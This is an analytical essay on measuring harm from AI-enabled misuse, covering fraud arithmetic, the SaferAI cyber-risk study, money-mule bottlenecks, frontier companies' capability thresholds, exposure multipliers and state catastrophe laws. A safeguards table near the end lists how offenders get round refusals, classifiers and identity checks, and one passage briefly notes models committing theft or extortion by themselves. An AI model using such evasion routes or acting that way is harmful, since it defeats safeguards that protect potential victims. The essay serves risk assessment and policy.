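A contagious disease needs no platform, advertising budget or shared software. Epidemiologists describe its spread with the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people that each infected person infects. If R is below 1, an outbreak that starts with one case fades out after an average of

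**1 / (1 − R)**

cases in total. For R = 0.5, that is two people. If R is above 1, the outbreak can grow. With R = 2, one case leads to two, then four, then eight, and after 13 such rounds more than 16,000 people have been infected. The growth slows when people become immune or change their behaviour.

The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people and killed five. Anthrax does not normally pass from one person to another, so the attack reached only people exposed to the contaminated mail. The sender would have had to post more letters to reach more people.

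If a biological agent is not contagious and each attempt infects at most one person, 10,000 successful attempts infect at most 10,000 people. A single release of a contagious agent could infect more people than that with no further effort by the attacker. Volume is therefore a poor guide to biological risk, although it matters a lot in fraud. AI would contribute before the release, if it helped someone obtain or make an agent that already spreads well, and would not need to help spread the disease.

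One release does not guarantee an outbreak, because the first few people infected may not infect anyone else. In a simple model with R = 2, an outbreak that begins with one case dies out by chance about one time in five. The chance is higher if a few people cause most of the infections, as happens with some diseases. Doctors and governments can also lower R with vaccines, treatment and isolation.

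Averages are misleading here. Suppose one attempt in a thousand starts an outbreak that infects a million people, and the other 999 infect nobody. The average r is 1,000, but no attempt infects 1,000 people. Someone who watched the first few hundred attempts would probably conclude that r was zero.

Some computer attacks spread in a similar way. A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, so its author needs to release it only once. Images can also spread when people share them. Kelley and colleagues note that in 2023 the American hotline for child abuse material received a million reports in a day for the first time, because of a single viral meme. Staff could cope only because software grouped the copies together. A million different AI-generated images would be much harder to sort.

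### Who can measure reach

| Field | What reach means | Who has the best data | What outsiders can see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Propaganda | people who read or watch it | site operators and social networks | public posts and shares |
| Image abuse | people who see the picture, especially those who know the victim | social networks and messaging services | public posts, if the platform allows access |
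| Fraud | people who see the advert or get the message | advertising platforms, e-mail and phone companies | some adverts, and leaked documents |
| Hacking | systems that an attack can get into | hosting and security companies | scans of the internet |
| Biology | people infected | hospitals and health authorities | published case counts |

Outsiders can measure potential reach best in hacking, because anyone can scan the internet. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* gave hourly updates on how many servers in each country were still running affected versions of PHP. It did not measure how many of these exposed servers attackers had broken into. Usually only a server's owner, or someone the owner asks for help, can find that out.

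Health authorities publish case counts, and laboratories can compare the genetic material from different patients to work out who probably infected whom. These methods measure reach well once an outbreak is under way, but early counts are usually too low because people with mild symptoms may never take a test.

Researchers who study image abuse and fraud depend on data from companies that the findings may embarrass. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, large platforms must give data to researchers who meet certain conditions. When AlgorithmWatch asked for data to study undressing tools, Apple and Google made it fairly easy to get data from their app stores. According to Marsh, Meta set burdensome rules, some of which made it harder to report the abusive material that researchers found.

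X refused the request outright in 2025, saying AlgorithmWatch had not shown how the research related to the risks covered by the law. It had rejected many other researchers in exactly the same words. At the end of that year, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. The Grok images began to spread a few weeks later.

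## How the four combine into harm

If AI multiplies the number of scam messages by five, the number of victims might rise fivefold, only double, or stay the same. The increase, if any, depends on who sends the extra messages, how many get through and how many recipients believe them.

### Three tools that do equal damage

Suppose 100 fraudsters each send 1,000 messages a month, each to a different person. Spam filters let 20 per cent through, one in 1,000 of the people who receive a message pays, and each victim loses $2,000. Of the 100,000 messages sent each month, 20,000 arrive, and the fraudsters take $40,000 from 20 victims. In the identity for expected harm, A is 100, n is 1,000, r is 0.2, p is 0.001 and h is $2,000.

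Now suppose that one of these AI tools appears:

- Tool A lowers the skill floor. It brings in 400 novices, who also send 1,000 messages each but write worse ones, so their success rate is only a quarter as high.
- Tool B lowers the marginal cost. The original 100 fraudsters now send 10,000 messages each. However, the filters react to heavy senders and never let more than 400 messages a month through from any one of them, so at most 40,000 arrive.
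- Tool C improves distribution. The same fraudsters send the same number of messages, but 40 per cent get past the filters.

| | Sent | Delivered | Victims | Losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 100,000 | 20,000 | 20 | $40,000 |
| Tool A | 500,000 | 100,000 | 40 | $80,000 |
| Tool B | 1,000,000 | 40,000 | 40 | $80,000 |
| Tool C | 100,000 | 40,000 | 40 | $80,000 |
| Tools A and C | 500,000 | 200,000 | 80 | $160,000 |
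| Tool B, no limit per sender | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 200 | $400,000 |

Each tool by itself doubles the losses. A researcher who counted messages sent would rate Tool B as the worst, with a tenfold rise, and Tool A as half as bad, and would miss Tool C because it doesn't change the volume. Counting the messages that arrive instead makes Tool A look much worse than the other two.

Tool A also shows the risk of multiplying a new number of actors by an old success rate. If the novices were as good as the original fraudsters, there would be 100 victims instead of 40, but the average success rate falls from 0.1 to 0.04 per cent. Someone could truthfully report that the average scam message had become less than half as effective, even though twice as many people were losing money. The novices might not stay long either, since each makes only $100 a month, compared with $400 for an experienced fraudster.

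With Tool B, a fraudster reaches the limit of 400 deliveries after sending 2,000 messages, and the other 8,000 have no effect. Without the limit, Tool B would be by far the most harmful of the three tools.

Tools A and C together cause four times the baseline losses, because the better delivery helps the novices as well as the original fraudsters. But adding Tool C to Tool B doesn't increase losses further, since those fraudsters have already reached the limit. Two tools that each double the harm can therefore quadruple it or only double it when combined, and testing each tool separately won't show which.

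### The SaferAI study

In December 2025 SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on measuring AI risk, published an attempt at this kind of calculation for real attacks. Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of attack, from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a government that steals missile designs. The others were data theft with bought passwords, the sale of stolen login details, attacks that overwhelm a website with traffic, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large electricity utilities.

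Each scenario has estimates for the number of actors, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. The chance of success was calculated by dividing the attack into steps from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, estimating the chance of completing each step given success at the previous one, and multiplying these probabilities.

Murray and colleagues started from a baseline in which AI gave attackers no real help, with numbers drawn mostly from data on past attacks. They then estimated the effect of AI using two tests of hacking ability. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking contests, and BountyBench uses real flaws that companies had paid people to report. An expert looked at one task and estimated, for example, how many ransomware groups would be active if they had an AI that could solve it and every easier task.

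For one scenario, ransomware against small companies, nine security experts gave a best guess and a range for each number, discussed their reasons in an online workshop and then revised their answers. Each expert made 50 estimates per round. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five imaginary specialists. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges to produce a spread of possible losses.

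With the best AI of autumn 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most in the amateur's invoice fraud. They fell for government espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or get in their way, but some of the fall may be an artefact. The baseline ranges were sometimes very lopsided, and the simulated experts tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ones, which lowered the average.

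### Efficacy, volume and target uplift

Murray and colleagues report three kinds of uplift, two of which have formulas:

**efficacy uplift = chance of success with AI / chance of success at baseline**

**volume uplift = (actors × attempts per actor) with AI / (actors × attempts per actor) at baseline**

If the damage per success stays the same, multiplying the two ratios gives the change in total harm. Their model has no separate factor for reach, so a message blocked by a filter would count as a failed attempt. On that basis, the three invented tools score as follows.

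| | Volume uplift | Efficacy uplift | Change in losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool A | 5 | 0.4 | × 2 |
| Tool B | 10 | 0.2 | × 2 |
| Tool C | 1 | 2 | × 2 |
| Tools A and C | 5 | 0.8 | × 4 |

Tool C is recorded here as a gain in efficacy, although the messages are no more persuasive than before. A company that saw this figure might train its staff to spot better-written scams instead of repairing its filter, which is the actual problem.

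In the nine real scenarios, volume rose most for invoice fraud and for data theft with bought passwords. Efficacy rose in every scenario except data theft and espionage. In the model, data theft became more harmful because there was more of it, while invoice fraud became both more common and more successful.

Target uplift is the ability to attack larger, richer or better-defended victims. It has no formula, so Murray and colleagues looked for it by comparing small and large targets in the ransomware and sabotage scenarios. AI increased the number of groups attacking small companies but hardly changed the number attacking large ones, which is the opposite of what target uplift would produce. The evidence for utilities was mixed, because more attackers turned to large ones but successful attacks on them increased less than those on small ones.

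### Dividing the credit

When several factors change at once, it is hard to say how much of the extra harm each one caused. Tools A and C each add 20 victims alone, but together they add 60. The remaining 20 are people whom the novices reach only because of Tool C, so neither tool would have added them alone.

Shapley attribution, a method from game theory, averages the harm each change adds over every order in which the changes could happen. If Tool A comes first, it adds 20 victims and Tool C then adds 40. If Tool C comes first, it adds 20 and Tool A then adds 40. Each tool adds 30 on average, so each is assigned half the harm.

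Murray and colleagues apply the method to the logarithm of expected harm. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each factor contributes the same amount whatever the order, and its credit is

**credit = ln(value with AI / value at baseline)**

They then divide each credit by the sum of all the credits, ignoring minus signs, to get a percentage. The next table shows the results for Tools A and C together.

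| Factor | Change | Credit | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actors | × 5 | 1.609 | 50% |
| Attempts per actor | × 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Reach per attempt | × 2 | 0.693 | 22% |
| Success rate | × 0.4 | −0.916 | −28% |
| Harm per success | × 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | × 4 | 1.386 | |

The extra actors account for the largest share, but Tool A also lowered the average success rate. Its two effects add up to 1.609 − 0.916 = 0.693, the same as Tool C's contribution.

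The result depends on which factors the analyst separates. If the analyst combines reach with the success rate, as in the SaferAI model, the chance that a sent message produces a victim falls by a fifth. The shares become 88 per cent for actors and −12 per cent for success, which would give an analyst no reason to suspect that Tool C existed.

The percentages also don't show how large the change in harm was, because they add up to 100, ignoring minus signs, whether expected losses rose by 5 per cent or fiftyfold. Because the method uses ratios, it also fails when a factor starts at zero.

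### What the study found about the factors, and its limits

No factor dominated across the nine scenarios. A factor that accounted for most of the change in one scenario could be negligible or even negative in another. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest factor, because the simulated experts thought that attacking more often would attract police attention and require more infrastructure. That reasoning may not hold for groups using the agentic frameworks of autumn 2026.

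The nine human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of actors, than about the chances of success, and the gap grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while estimates of the number of actors have no similar limit. In the ransomware scenario, attackers already had a 60 per cent chance of getting into a company's systems, so no AI could raise that figure by more than two-thirds.

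The experts also disagreed about what keeps people out of ransomware. Some said the main barrier was joining an established operation, which isn't a technical problem. LockBit, for example, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work alone with old, publicly available code. Some replied that victims take a threat more seriously when it comes from a gang they have heard of.

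The simulated experts are the study's main weakness. On the one scenario that human experts also assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human estimates on average, but their quantities were as much as 70 per cent lower. The human experts expected a much larger increase in total harm, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. If the simulated experts made the same error in the other eight scenarios, the study understates the total increase there. It would also understate the contributions of actors, attempts and damage, so the finding that no factor dominates is less secure.

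The two tests were also a poor match for some of the scenarios. Neither measures the ability to deceive people, yet the largest increase was in a fraud that depends on deception. Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers could use AI without restrictions and that defenders would not respond, and both assumptions raise the estimates. They measured harm only in money, and they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

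The study's results for "state of the art" AI also describe much weaker systems than those now available. The best model in the study solved about 55 per cent of the Cybench tasks it attempted, while Anterola and colleagues put the leading score at about 93 per cent in July 2026.

### Stolen passwords and money mules

The delivery limit in the invented example is a bottleneck, because sending more messages makes no difference once the fraudsters reach it. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) describes a real bottleneck in the theft of money from American bank accounts.

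A thief with a stolen password can move money out of an account but usually can't keep it. Federal rules require American banks to refund almost all of what a consumer loses to an unauthorised electronic transfer. Florêncio and Herley infer that banks must be able to reverse such transfers. Otherwise, a dishonest customer could move their savings to an account they secretly controlled, report a theft and collect the same sum again from the bank.

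Thieves use money mules, people who receive stolen money and pass it on. Many mules think they have a legitimate work-from-home job. In one worked example, a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 abroad. When the victim complains, the bank refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The mule ends up $8,100 worse off, the same amount the thief gained.

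Thieves had many more stolen bank passwords than mules to move the money. Researchers who studied one network of infected computers found 8,310 bank passwords in ten days, or about 300,000 a year. Brian Krebs, a journalist who had interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most made only one transfer. At that rate, thieves would have needed about 300,000 mules a year to use the passwords from that one network. Cisco claimed that there might be as many as 10,000 stolen logins for every one that the available mules could handle.

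Sellers offered stolen logins for 5 per cent or less of the money in the account, which also suggests that getting the money out was the harder part. However, these were advertised prices. Florêncio and Herley knew of no study that had observed an actual sale, and some sellers were probably trying to cheat the buyers.

In simplified form, the number of thefts is whichever is smaller:

**thefts = min(stolen passwords, transfers that mules can make)**

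If thieves have 300,000 stolen passwords but only enough mules for 3,000 transfers, they can commit only 3,000 thefts. An AI tool that doubled the number of passwords would not increase thefts, while one that doubled the number of mules would double them. For the same reason, the 2010 paper *Phishing and Money Mules* concluded that a small reduction in stolen accounts would not reduce fraud at all. Extra passwords may still help thieves a little by letting them choose richer accounts.

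According to *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (jabenninghoff, 2012), Krebs objected to the claim that mules are the real victims. He argued that the main victims are small and medium-sized businesses, which have to bear such losses themselves. This is a serious objection to that claim, but it doesn't affect the argument that getting the money out is the bottleneck, since thieves who rob a business also have to do that.

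The bottleneck may have moved since 2011. Cryptocurrency lets criminals take payments that no bank can reverse, and many scammers now persuade victims to send the money themselves. AI might also help recruit mules, because it is good at writing convincing job adverts. Other crimes have different limits. The ransomware gang that told a paying victim in October 2026 that it was too busy to negotiate may have been short of people to collect the money.

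### Weak steps in a chain

If one step of a multi-step attack rarely succeeds, improving the other steps still increases the harm, but that step limits the increase.

In the SaferAI study's ransomware scenario, for example, attackers at baseline had a 60 per cent chance of getting in, 50 per cent of running their software, 70 per cent of gaining greater control of the system, 65 per cent of spreading to other machines, 80 per cent of locking the data and about 30 per cent of being paid. Multiplying these gives a 3 per cent chance of a paid ransom, leaving aside a few steps that nearly always work. If AI made the first five steps certain, the chance would rise about ninefold, to 30 per cent. Better hacking could not raise it further, because the rest would depend on the victim's decision to pay. Several experts in the workshop thought this decision depended on company policy and professional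 negotiators, and that AI would change it little.

Anterola and colleagues apply similar reasoning to biological attacks, where they see physical work and tacit knowledge as the weak steps. Suppose someone has a 50 per cent chance of making a sound plan and a 1 per cent chance of carrying it out. Perfect advice on planning would double the overall chance, but only from 0.5 to 1 per cent. Help that raised the chance of carrying out the plan from 1 to 50 per cent would raise the overall chance to 25 per cent.

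They regard this protection as temporary, because laboratory automation and AI design tools may weaken the physical barriers too. It is also weaker where a stage can be completed in more than one way. If two independent routes each have a 10 per cent chance of working, someone who can try both has a 19 per cent chance of completing the stage. An analyst who considered only one route would underestimate the risk by almost half.

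### The case for a single figure

Expected harm measures how many people get hurt and how badly, which most people care about more than how many messages criminals send. Skill, cost, volume and distribution matter because they affect expected harm.

The four dimensions also affect one another, so looking at each separately can mislead. One tool might lower the skill required, which would raise the number of actors and reduce their average success rate. Another might lower costs and increase volume, which would trigger filters. Money can also replace skill, as when someone pays for hundreds of runs of a model to find a software flaw. An analyst who reported each change correctly but never multiplied them together could still be wrong about whether harm had risen.

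A common unit also makes different dangers comparable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues that a company can then set its limits at the same level for hacking as for biological and chemical weapons and divide its safety budget consistently. Otherwise, it might unknowingly guard against a small danger more strictly than a large one.

Publishing a total also makes it harder to choose a flattering number. The maker of Tool B could truthfully say that its product had made no message more convincing, even though the tool had doubled the losses.

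### The case against a single figure

An estimate of harm made by multiplying several factors is only as reliable as the least certain one. If researchers know the success rate to within 20 per cent but can only put the number of attackers between 100 and 1,000, the total is uncertain by more than a factor of ten, and the precise success rate does little to narrow it. This is a realistic worry because trials can measure skill fairly directly, while estimates of the number of attackers are often guesses.

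Using inputs they describe as illustrative, Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime. The estimate is proportional to the present cost, which they take to be $500 billion but which could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That uncertainty alone gives a range of about $14 billion to $136 billion. They also assume that AI does nothing to help defenders. If defenders' AI cancelled three-quarters of the extra harm from common crimes such as phishing, the estimate would fall to about $31 billion.

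About 73 per cent of the $68 billion comes from those common crimes. A total dominated by ordinary fraud could hide a large change in the risk of something rarer and more serious, such as an attack on a power grid.

An average also doesn't show how the harm is spread. A guaranteed loss of $80,000 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $80 million have the same expected value, but few people would treat them alike. Regulators in other industries often avoid this problem by setting separate limits for several levels of severity. For example, they may allow accidents that kill one person to be more frequent than accidents that kill a hundred.

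Different causes also need different remedies. In the invented example, each tool doubles the losses, so the total doesn't show which remedy would work. A limit of 1,000 messages per sender would undo all the extra harm from Tool B but none from Tools A or C. Repairing the filter so that it again stops 80 per cent of messages would undo the effect of Tool C but wouldn't stop the novices using Tool A.

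Some harms have no agreed unit of measurement. Murray and colleagues measure harm in dollars, while Anterola and colleagues count casualties from biological attacks. For sexual image abuse, people disagree about whether an image that nobody else sees does any harm, and converting the harm to dollars wouldn't settle that disagreement.

A single figure is also easy to manipulate. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that limits based on estimated risk give companies a reason to produce low estimates. If a company lowered each of the five factors in the identity by 20 per cent, the total would fall by two-thirds, although no single change would look unreasonable.

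The objections about evidence are stronger for some harms than for others. For fraud and common kinds of hacking, researchers have enough data to justify calculating a total, provided they publish its range and the factors alongside it. For biological attacks, two of the main inputs are close to guesswork. Multiplying them would produce a number that looked more reliable than it was, so it is better to report the evidence on skill without a total.

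### What the four dimensions leave out

Harm also depends on several factors outside the four dimensions, most obviously the success rate. If AI makes a scam message twice as likely to fool each recipient, the number of victims doubles even if the same fraudsters send the same number of messages to the same people at the same cost.

The severity of each attack is also a separate factor. In the SaferAI workshop, some experts thought ransom payments would change little, because gangs already base their demands on what a company can afford. Others expected crueller attacks, such as threats to harm hospital patients, which could bring in much more money.

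Average severity is especially hard to estimate, because a few extreme cases can account for most of it. If 999 of 1,000 attacks cost $100,000 each and the other costs $1 billion, the average is about $1.1 million, and the largest attack accounts for about 90 per cent of it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss such extremes, because they ask experts about averages and people find it hard to estimate rare disasters intuitively.

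Speed can increase both the number of attempts and the chance that each one succeeds. Suppose a company takes seven days to install a security fix and hackers need five days to build an attack, which leaves them two days to use it. If AI lets them build it in one day, they have six days. The hackers in the workshop's scenario might also benefit from moving faster once inside a network, because defenders would have less time to catch them. Some of the experts doubted this because automated defences can react just as fast.

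Finally, a higher skill ceiling could let a few experts do something nobody could do before. This is easy to miss because it may add no new actors or attempts. The simulated experts in the SaferAI study expected this kind of effect in the attack on a large electricity utility. They thought the AI of 2025 could not help much with the sophisticated attacks required, but a model able to solve every task in the tests probably could.

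An entirely new kind of attack is even harder to include, because its baseline is zero and there are no past cases to estimate the other factors from. Murray and colleagues say such attacks would need a different method from theirs.

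## What safety thresholds count and which dimension each safeguard acts on

The companies that build the most capable AI models have written policies that set capability thresholds, which are the abilities that would require them to add protections. These thresholds measure different things, so a company can follow its policy and still miss a change in harm. For example, a tool that lets experienced criminals work ten times as fast would not cross a threshold based only on how much a model helps beginners.

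### What the companies' thresholds name

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues compared the thresholds of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The table paraphrases those thresholds, with Anthropic's upper biology threshold updated, and matches each to the dimensions of uplift.

| Threshold | What a model must do to reach it | Dimension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, biology, High | help novices create known threats | skill floor |
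| OpenAI, biology, Critical | help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or do the whole job without people | skill ceiling, labour |
| OpenAI, hacking, High | remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks | cost, volume |
| OpenAI, hacking, Critical | exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or carry out new kinds of attack, without people | skill ceiling, labour |
| Google DeepMind, biology | help actors with low to medium resources, adding expected harm "at severe scale" | skill floor, cost, total harm |
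| Google DeepMind, hacking | help with high-impact attacks, adding expected harm "at severe scale" | total harm |
| Anthropic, biology, lower | significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds | skill floor |
| Anthropic, biology, upper | stand in for world-leading specialists in developing a new weapon | skill ceiling |
| Anthropic, hacking | no threshold in the versions compared | none |

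The companies agree most closely about novices in biology. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and compares the model's help with a fixed baseline of unlimited access to 2021 tools. OpenAI associates this threshold with biological and chemical attacks becoming more likely and more frequent. The threshold measures skill, but the harm it is meant to prevent also depends on how many people would try.

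Anthropic has found its biology thresholds hard to apply. In an April 2026 system card, it wrote that it could not be confident whether a model passed the lower threshold. The upper threshold then covered models that could "significantly help" well-supported expert teams, and Anthropic acknowledged that, read literally, many models already did. Anthropic revised the upper threshold in May. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a model must now be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. This changes which dimension counts, although Anthropic calls it a clarification. A model that only saved such specialists months of work could have met the old wording but might not meet the new one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July.

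OpenAI's High threshold for hacking concerns scale, and the company says it worries that automation will increase the volume of existing kinds of attack. A critical essay, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the threshold requires "automating", when AI could make human hackers far more effective before it automates their work. The wording is open to some interpretation, because OpenAI gives automation as one way of removing bottlenecks. But a company that looked only for automation could miss a large increase in what each hacker achieves.

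OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on how the company meets its legal duties, divides hacking ability into three tiers. The lowest covers help with known methods, and its examples include "coordinated campaigns affecting multiple organizations". The second covers the removal of bottlenecks for small organisations. Much of the help the FortiGate intruder got from AI might therefore belong in the lowest tier, even though the campaign compromised more than 600 devices. The tiers depend more on how novel and autonomous an attack is than on how many victims it has.

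Google DeepMind's hacking threshold comes closest to expected harm as defined by the identity. A rise in any factor could trigger it, so it can catch risks that a threshold about skill alone would miss. However, the company has to estimate the total harm, which is uncertain, and "severe scale" is not a number. The wording in the table dates from September 2025. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April 2026, added a lower level to catch "significant" rather than severe risks. It applies this level to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but not to hacking.

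No threshold in the table is about distribution. OpenAI's explanation of its Critical biology threshold comes closest, because it mentions that a new agent might spread easily.

### When two companies tested similar abilities

In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in six of ten. OpenAI classed its model as High and introduced safeguards, including a programme that gives trusted users wider access. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking, so it required no response, though Anthropic may have taken precautions anyway.

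Anterola and colleagues propose, as a common minimum, that any model that can complete the whole simulated attack should trigger stronger safeguards. They fix the budget at 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models process) because a model that fails on this budget may succeed on a larger one. Without a fixed budget, a company could keep a model below the threshold by testing it with fewer tokens.

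To avoid relying on one lucky attempt, they would act only when the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero. This precaution has no effect, because a single success always puts the lower end above zero with the type of interval they chose. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25 per cent. Requiring two successes, or a lower end above 5 per cent, would prevent a single lucky attempt from triggering action.

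OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking was first applied in practice a few months later. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached that level (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026), and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had. Experts had watched the model find unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, strengthened its safeguards and released the model on 3 September (*Safety overview*, 2026). Crossing the highest threshold therefore led to delay and restrictions, but the release still went ahead. The company had already said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework.

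### Fraud and image abuse

Neither fraud nor sexual image abuse has a threshold in these policies. Google DeepMind's misuse categories are hacking, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's later document has the same three and adds loss of control over a model. Its manipulation category covers influence operations and elections, and OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory. Theft and extortion appear only under loss of control, as things a model might do by itself.

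The omission follows from how the companies define the problem. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. All losses reported to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2025 came to about $21 billion, far below that threshold. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it did not meet this definition of severe harm.

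Both companies have other rules against less severe harms such as fraud and fake nudes, even though their frameworks set no thresholds for them. When a model reaches a biology threshold, the company must show that its safeguards are sufficient before release, but the frameworks set no equivalent test for a model that could double the number of romance scams.

OpenAI's framework recognises several dimensions in its criteria for which harms to track. A harm qualifies only if it could not be achieved with older tools "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". These correspond roughly to volume or distribution, skill, and cost. A company could apply the same test to fraud if it removed the severity requirement.

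### The exposure multiplier

A model locked inside a company's offices poses less risk of misuse than the same model on every laptop. Anterola and colleagues represent this with an exposure multiplier, s:

**harm under a given release = s × harm with public access**

Public access here means that customers' software can send requests to a model running on the company's computers, and s is set at 1 for that case. Restricting the model to approved customers puts s below 1. Releasing the weights can put it above 1, because people can then copy the model, retrain it, remove its safeguards and build it into other tools. The variable s measures how widely the tool spreads and how freely people can use it, which is different from distribution as one of the four dimensions.

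Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would cause $68 billion of harm a year. To bring that below $1 billion, s would have to be about 0.015, which means restrictions would have to remove 98.5 per cent of the harm. They conclude that only internal use clearly achieves this. Access for approved customers might, but an auditor would need to know how often identity checks accept impostors, how often users defeat the safeguards, and how many accounts criminals steal or buy. Anterola and colleagues assumed their multipliers rather than measuring them.

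A single multiplier also doesn't show which attackers a restriction stops. About $50 billion of their estimate comes from common crimes such as phishing, and the other $18 billion comes from more skilled attacks. Skilled attackers can get past identity checks by stealing an approved customer's login. If the checks prevented 99 per cent of the common crimes but only half of the skilled attacks, about $9.6 billion would remain and s would be 0.14, more than nine times too high. Their fuller equation would show the problem because it allows a separate multiplier for each type of attack.

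The multiplier also depends on what else criminals can use. If they can download an equally capable model, restricting this one will mostly change which model they use. When Google DeepMind decides whether a risk is acceptable, it considers both the available alternatives and how widely it will deploy the model.

### Why biology has no numerical limit

Anterola and colleagues could roughly estimate the harm from hacking because investigators can count attacks, observe how often they succeed and add up the losses. Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for that. Experts can supply estimates, but there is no record of past attacks to check them against.

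The available tests don't fill the gap. A good indicator would cover an attack from planning to release, leave room for better models to score higher, and have support from people outside the company that designed it. The simulated company network comes close for hacking. Biology tests mostly cover planning and some of the laboratory work, and Anterola and colleagues found none for the delivery stage. Models already get near-perfect scores on some of the planning tests, so those tests can't measure further progress.

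Anthropic's uplift trials cover more of the process. In these trials, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as people without it, and people with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high, just under the company's warning level of 2. Opus 4.6 then seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so the rise toward 2 and the later drop may both be noise, and whether a model crossed a limit set at exactly 2 would have depended on that noise.

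Anterola and colleagues describe a possible limit. Experts would estimate how much AI improves the chance of completing each stage, and a computer simulation would combine those estimates many times to reflect their uncertainty. Safeguards would become mandatory if, for example, at least a tenth of the simulated results showed the overall chance of success doubling, and if the gains came at the stages that now stop most people. Under the second condition, better planning advice alone would not trigger the safeguards. That condition cannot be applied yet because nobody has produced suitable estimates for those stages.

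### One catastrophe or many small harms

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI developers to address catastrophic risk. Both set the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. In California, the harm must also come from a single incident. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 set the threshold at 100 people.

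OpenAI uses the same figures in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, though it mentions only deaths. The company's *Preparedness Framework* sets a much higher bar, with a financial threshold more than a hundred times higher, so OpenAI works with two definitions of disaster.

The definitions leave out harm that builds up through many small crimes. Losses in the FBI's 2025 complaints linked to AI averaged around $40,000. A hundred times as many such cases would bring the total to about $90 billion a year, but a typical case would still be far below the threshold. Most of the harm in Anterola and colleagues' estimate also comes from events too small to count under the definitions. They compare their yearly total with the $1 billion figure only for scale.

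It is also difficult to decide what counts as one incident. If an attack like the one on Plaid, which affected about 2,200 businesses, cost each of them $500,000, the damage would be $1.1 billion. That exceeds the threshold if the whole attack counts as one incident, but not if each breach counts separately. A law that applies its threshold to single incidents therefore covers harm from wide distribution, which can turn one attempt into a catastrophe, but almost entirely misses harm that accumulates over many separate attempts.

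California's definition covers expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A $2 billion attack may therefore fall outside the definition if a criminal directs the AI throughout.

Defenders of the narrow definition can reply that other laws already deal with smaller harms. Fraud, hacking and sharing sexual images without consent are crimes whether or not the offender uses AI, and consumer-protection agencies can act against companies. They can also cite *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which argues that people will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse, and that a company can then withdraw a model it runs on its own computers. A disaster that kills thousands may give no chance to respond, so it makes sense to demand more preparation for it.

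That reply is convincing about punishment but weaker about prevention. A fraud law applies to the fraudster after the crime. It generally doesn't require a developer to estimate beforehand how many more frauds its model will make possible, or to report the total afterwards. The argument about warning also assumes that somebody is counting AI-enabled frauds, but the available counts are poor, and nobody can withdraw a model whose weights are public.

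SB 53 doesn't set a common capability threshold, even for catastrophes. Anterola and colleagues point out that it penalises a developer for breaking its own framework rather than for failing to meet a shared standard. Requiring yearly reports of known misuse by type would be a modest change, and it would reveal a growing number of small harms even if none of them met the definition of a catastrophe.

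### Which dimension each safeguard acts on

CSIS recommends that safeguards target the specific barrier that AI is weakening. The table matches common safeguards to the dimension or factor they mainly affect.

| Safeguard | Acts mainly on | How an offender may get round it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals and misuse classifiers | skill | use a more permissive model or copy someone's workaround |
| Higher prices | cost | steal access or run a free model |
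| Identity checks and account limits | cost, volume | steal, buy or borrow accounts |
| Advertising rules, filters, takedown duties | distribution | move to another platform or to private messages |
| DNA synthesis screening | success rate | look for another supplier or source |
| Software patching | success rate | attack people who have not installed the patch |

Safeguards match the four dimensions only approximately. A refusal may stop a beginner completely but take up only an hour of an expert's time, so the same safeguard acts on skill for the beginner and on cost for the expert.

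### Refusals and classifiers

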